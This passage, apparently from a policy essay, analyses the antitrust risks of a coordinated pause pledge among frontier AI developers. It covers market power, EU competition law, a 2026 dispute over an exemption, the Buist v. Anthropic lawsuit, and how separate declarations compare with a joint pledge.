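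Felstead compares the legal risk of three versions of coordinated pausing, Alaga and Schuett's scheme for stopping work after a model fails a safety test. When each company decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the highest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

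### Coverage and market power

The developers who would do most to make the pledge effective would also make it most worrying as a cartel. If only D and E slowed down, the world would be little safer, and their customers could switch to the other three developers, which have 80% of the compute. If all five slowed down, customers would have nowhere else to go. If four slowed down, the signers would fear the fifth as a free rider, but a competition authority would see it as the rival that keeps customers from depending on the other four.

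Lower coverage might help the signers if a court applied the rule of reason, which considers market power, but it would not help if the court treated the pledge as illegal per se.

European law creates a similar conflict. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but only if they do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Britain's Competition Act has similar rules. The European Commission applied the exception in 1999, when it allowed Europe's main washing machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, partly because this would reduce pollution. But those companies continued to compete on better machines, whereas frontier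 developers would be slowing the improvement of their best products.

Several ways of getting a holdout to join would add to the legal risk. If A to D paid E to join, they would be paying a competitor to limit its output. If they refused to deal with E until it joined, they could face a separate group-boycott claim. A government could impose similar disadvantages on holdouts, for instance through its own purchasing rules, with much less legal difficulty.

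### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In September, describing the second step of his plan, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help to pace AI are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Huamani quotes him as saying that the government doesn't have to join talks between labs, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

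A waiver that covered only conversations might let five companies negotiate a mutual pledge, but it would not necessarily protect them once they had signed it and slowed down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators to request something much larger, a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

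Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They evidently think that safety talks can begin without an exemption, since they offer a way to structure the talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Miller, a lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests, because existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But much joint safety work, such as sharing test methods, is less risky than a slowdown.

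The government's first response was hostile. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors, and that letting them coordinate would make this worse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

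Ferguson's objection is stronger against the whole package than against a pledge alone. A pledge binds only its signers, so a newcomer that stays out can keep racing and catch up. The pledge would protect the leaders only if they also persuaded the government to restrict newcomers, or used suppliers to slow newcomers down.

Congress has considered a narrower exemption. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed in July would protect AI labs that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). As described, it would not cover a promise to slow down. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the negotiations.

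For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that such rivals need no exemption but would benefit from guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Only one answer in the published summary was open to a formal exemption. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

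Guidance may already be on the way, since by June the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety work. An earlier Felstead article in Lawfare had suggested a safe harbor modeled on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. Clearer guidance would reduce that fear, but a letter from the Justice Department doesn't prevent customers or states from suing.

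### Whether separate declarations would avoid the problem

Each developer could publish its own promise instead of signing a joint document. American courts don't infer an agreement from parallel conduct alone, even when each company acts with its rivals in mind. A lawsuit filed on 18 September will help test how far this rule protects AI companies that speak in public.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four paying users of AI products accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order stopping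 the alleged agreement. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and Huamani reports that they don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

The complaint also presents Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway. The day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

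The plaintiffs' case has a weakness because the September posts contained no threshold, shared limit or starting date. Five declarations with matching activation conditions would supply all three. The table gives a rough judgment of the risk, based on Felstead's point that a section 1 case depends on an agreement.

| What a developer declares | What triggers the duty | Antitrust risk | Protection from racing rivals |
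|---|---|---|---|
| "We will wait 14 days after each major training run." | Nothing | Low | None |
| "We will wait 90 days while our nearest rival is at least six months behind." | A fact about a rival's models | Fairly low | Good, but only for a leader |
| "We will wait 90 days once three rivals have published this promise." | The rivals' own promises | High | The same as a quorum of four |

Separate declarations therefore help only when they do not work like a mutual pledge. They are a legally safer way to get the modest restraint that each developer would choose alone, but any greater restraint requires coordination.

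The drafters could add lawfulness to the activation condition, so that the pledge binds once four developers have signed and Congress has authorized it. Signing would then be less risky, and the companies would have a specific text to show legislators. Congress could also block the pledge by not acting.

Felstead would prefer a law that requires frontier developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also bind developers that had refused to sign, and it would need no threshold of signatures. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.
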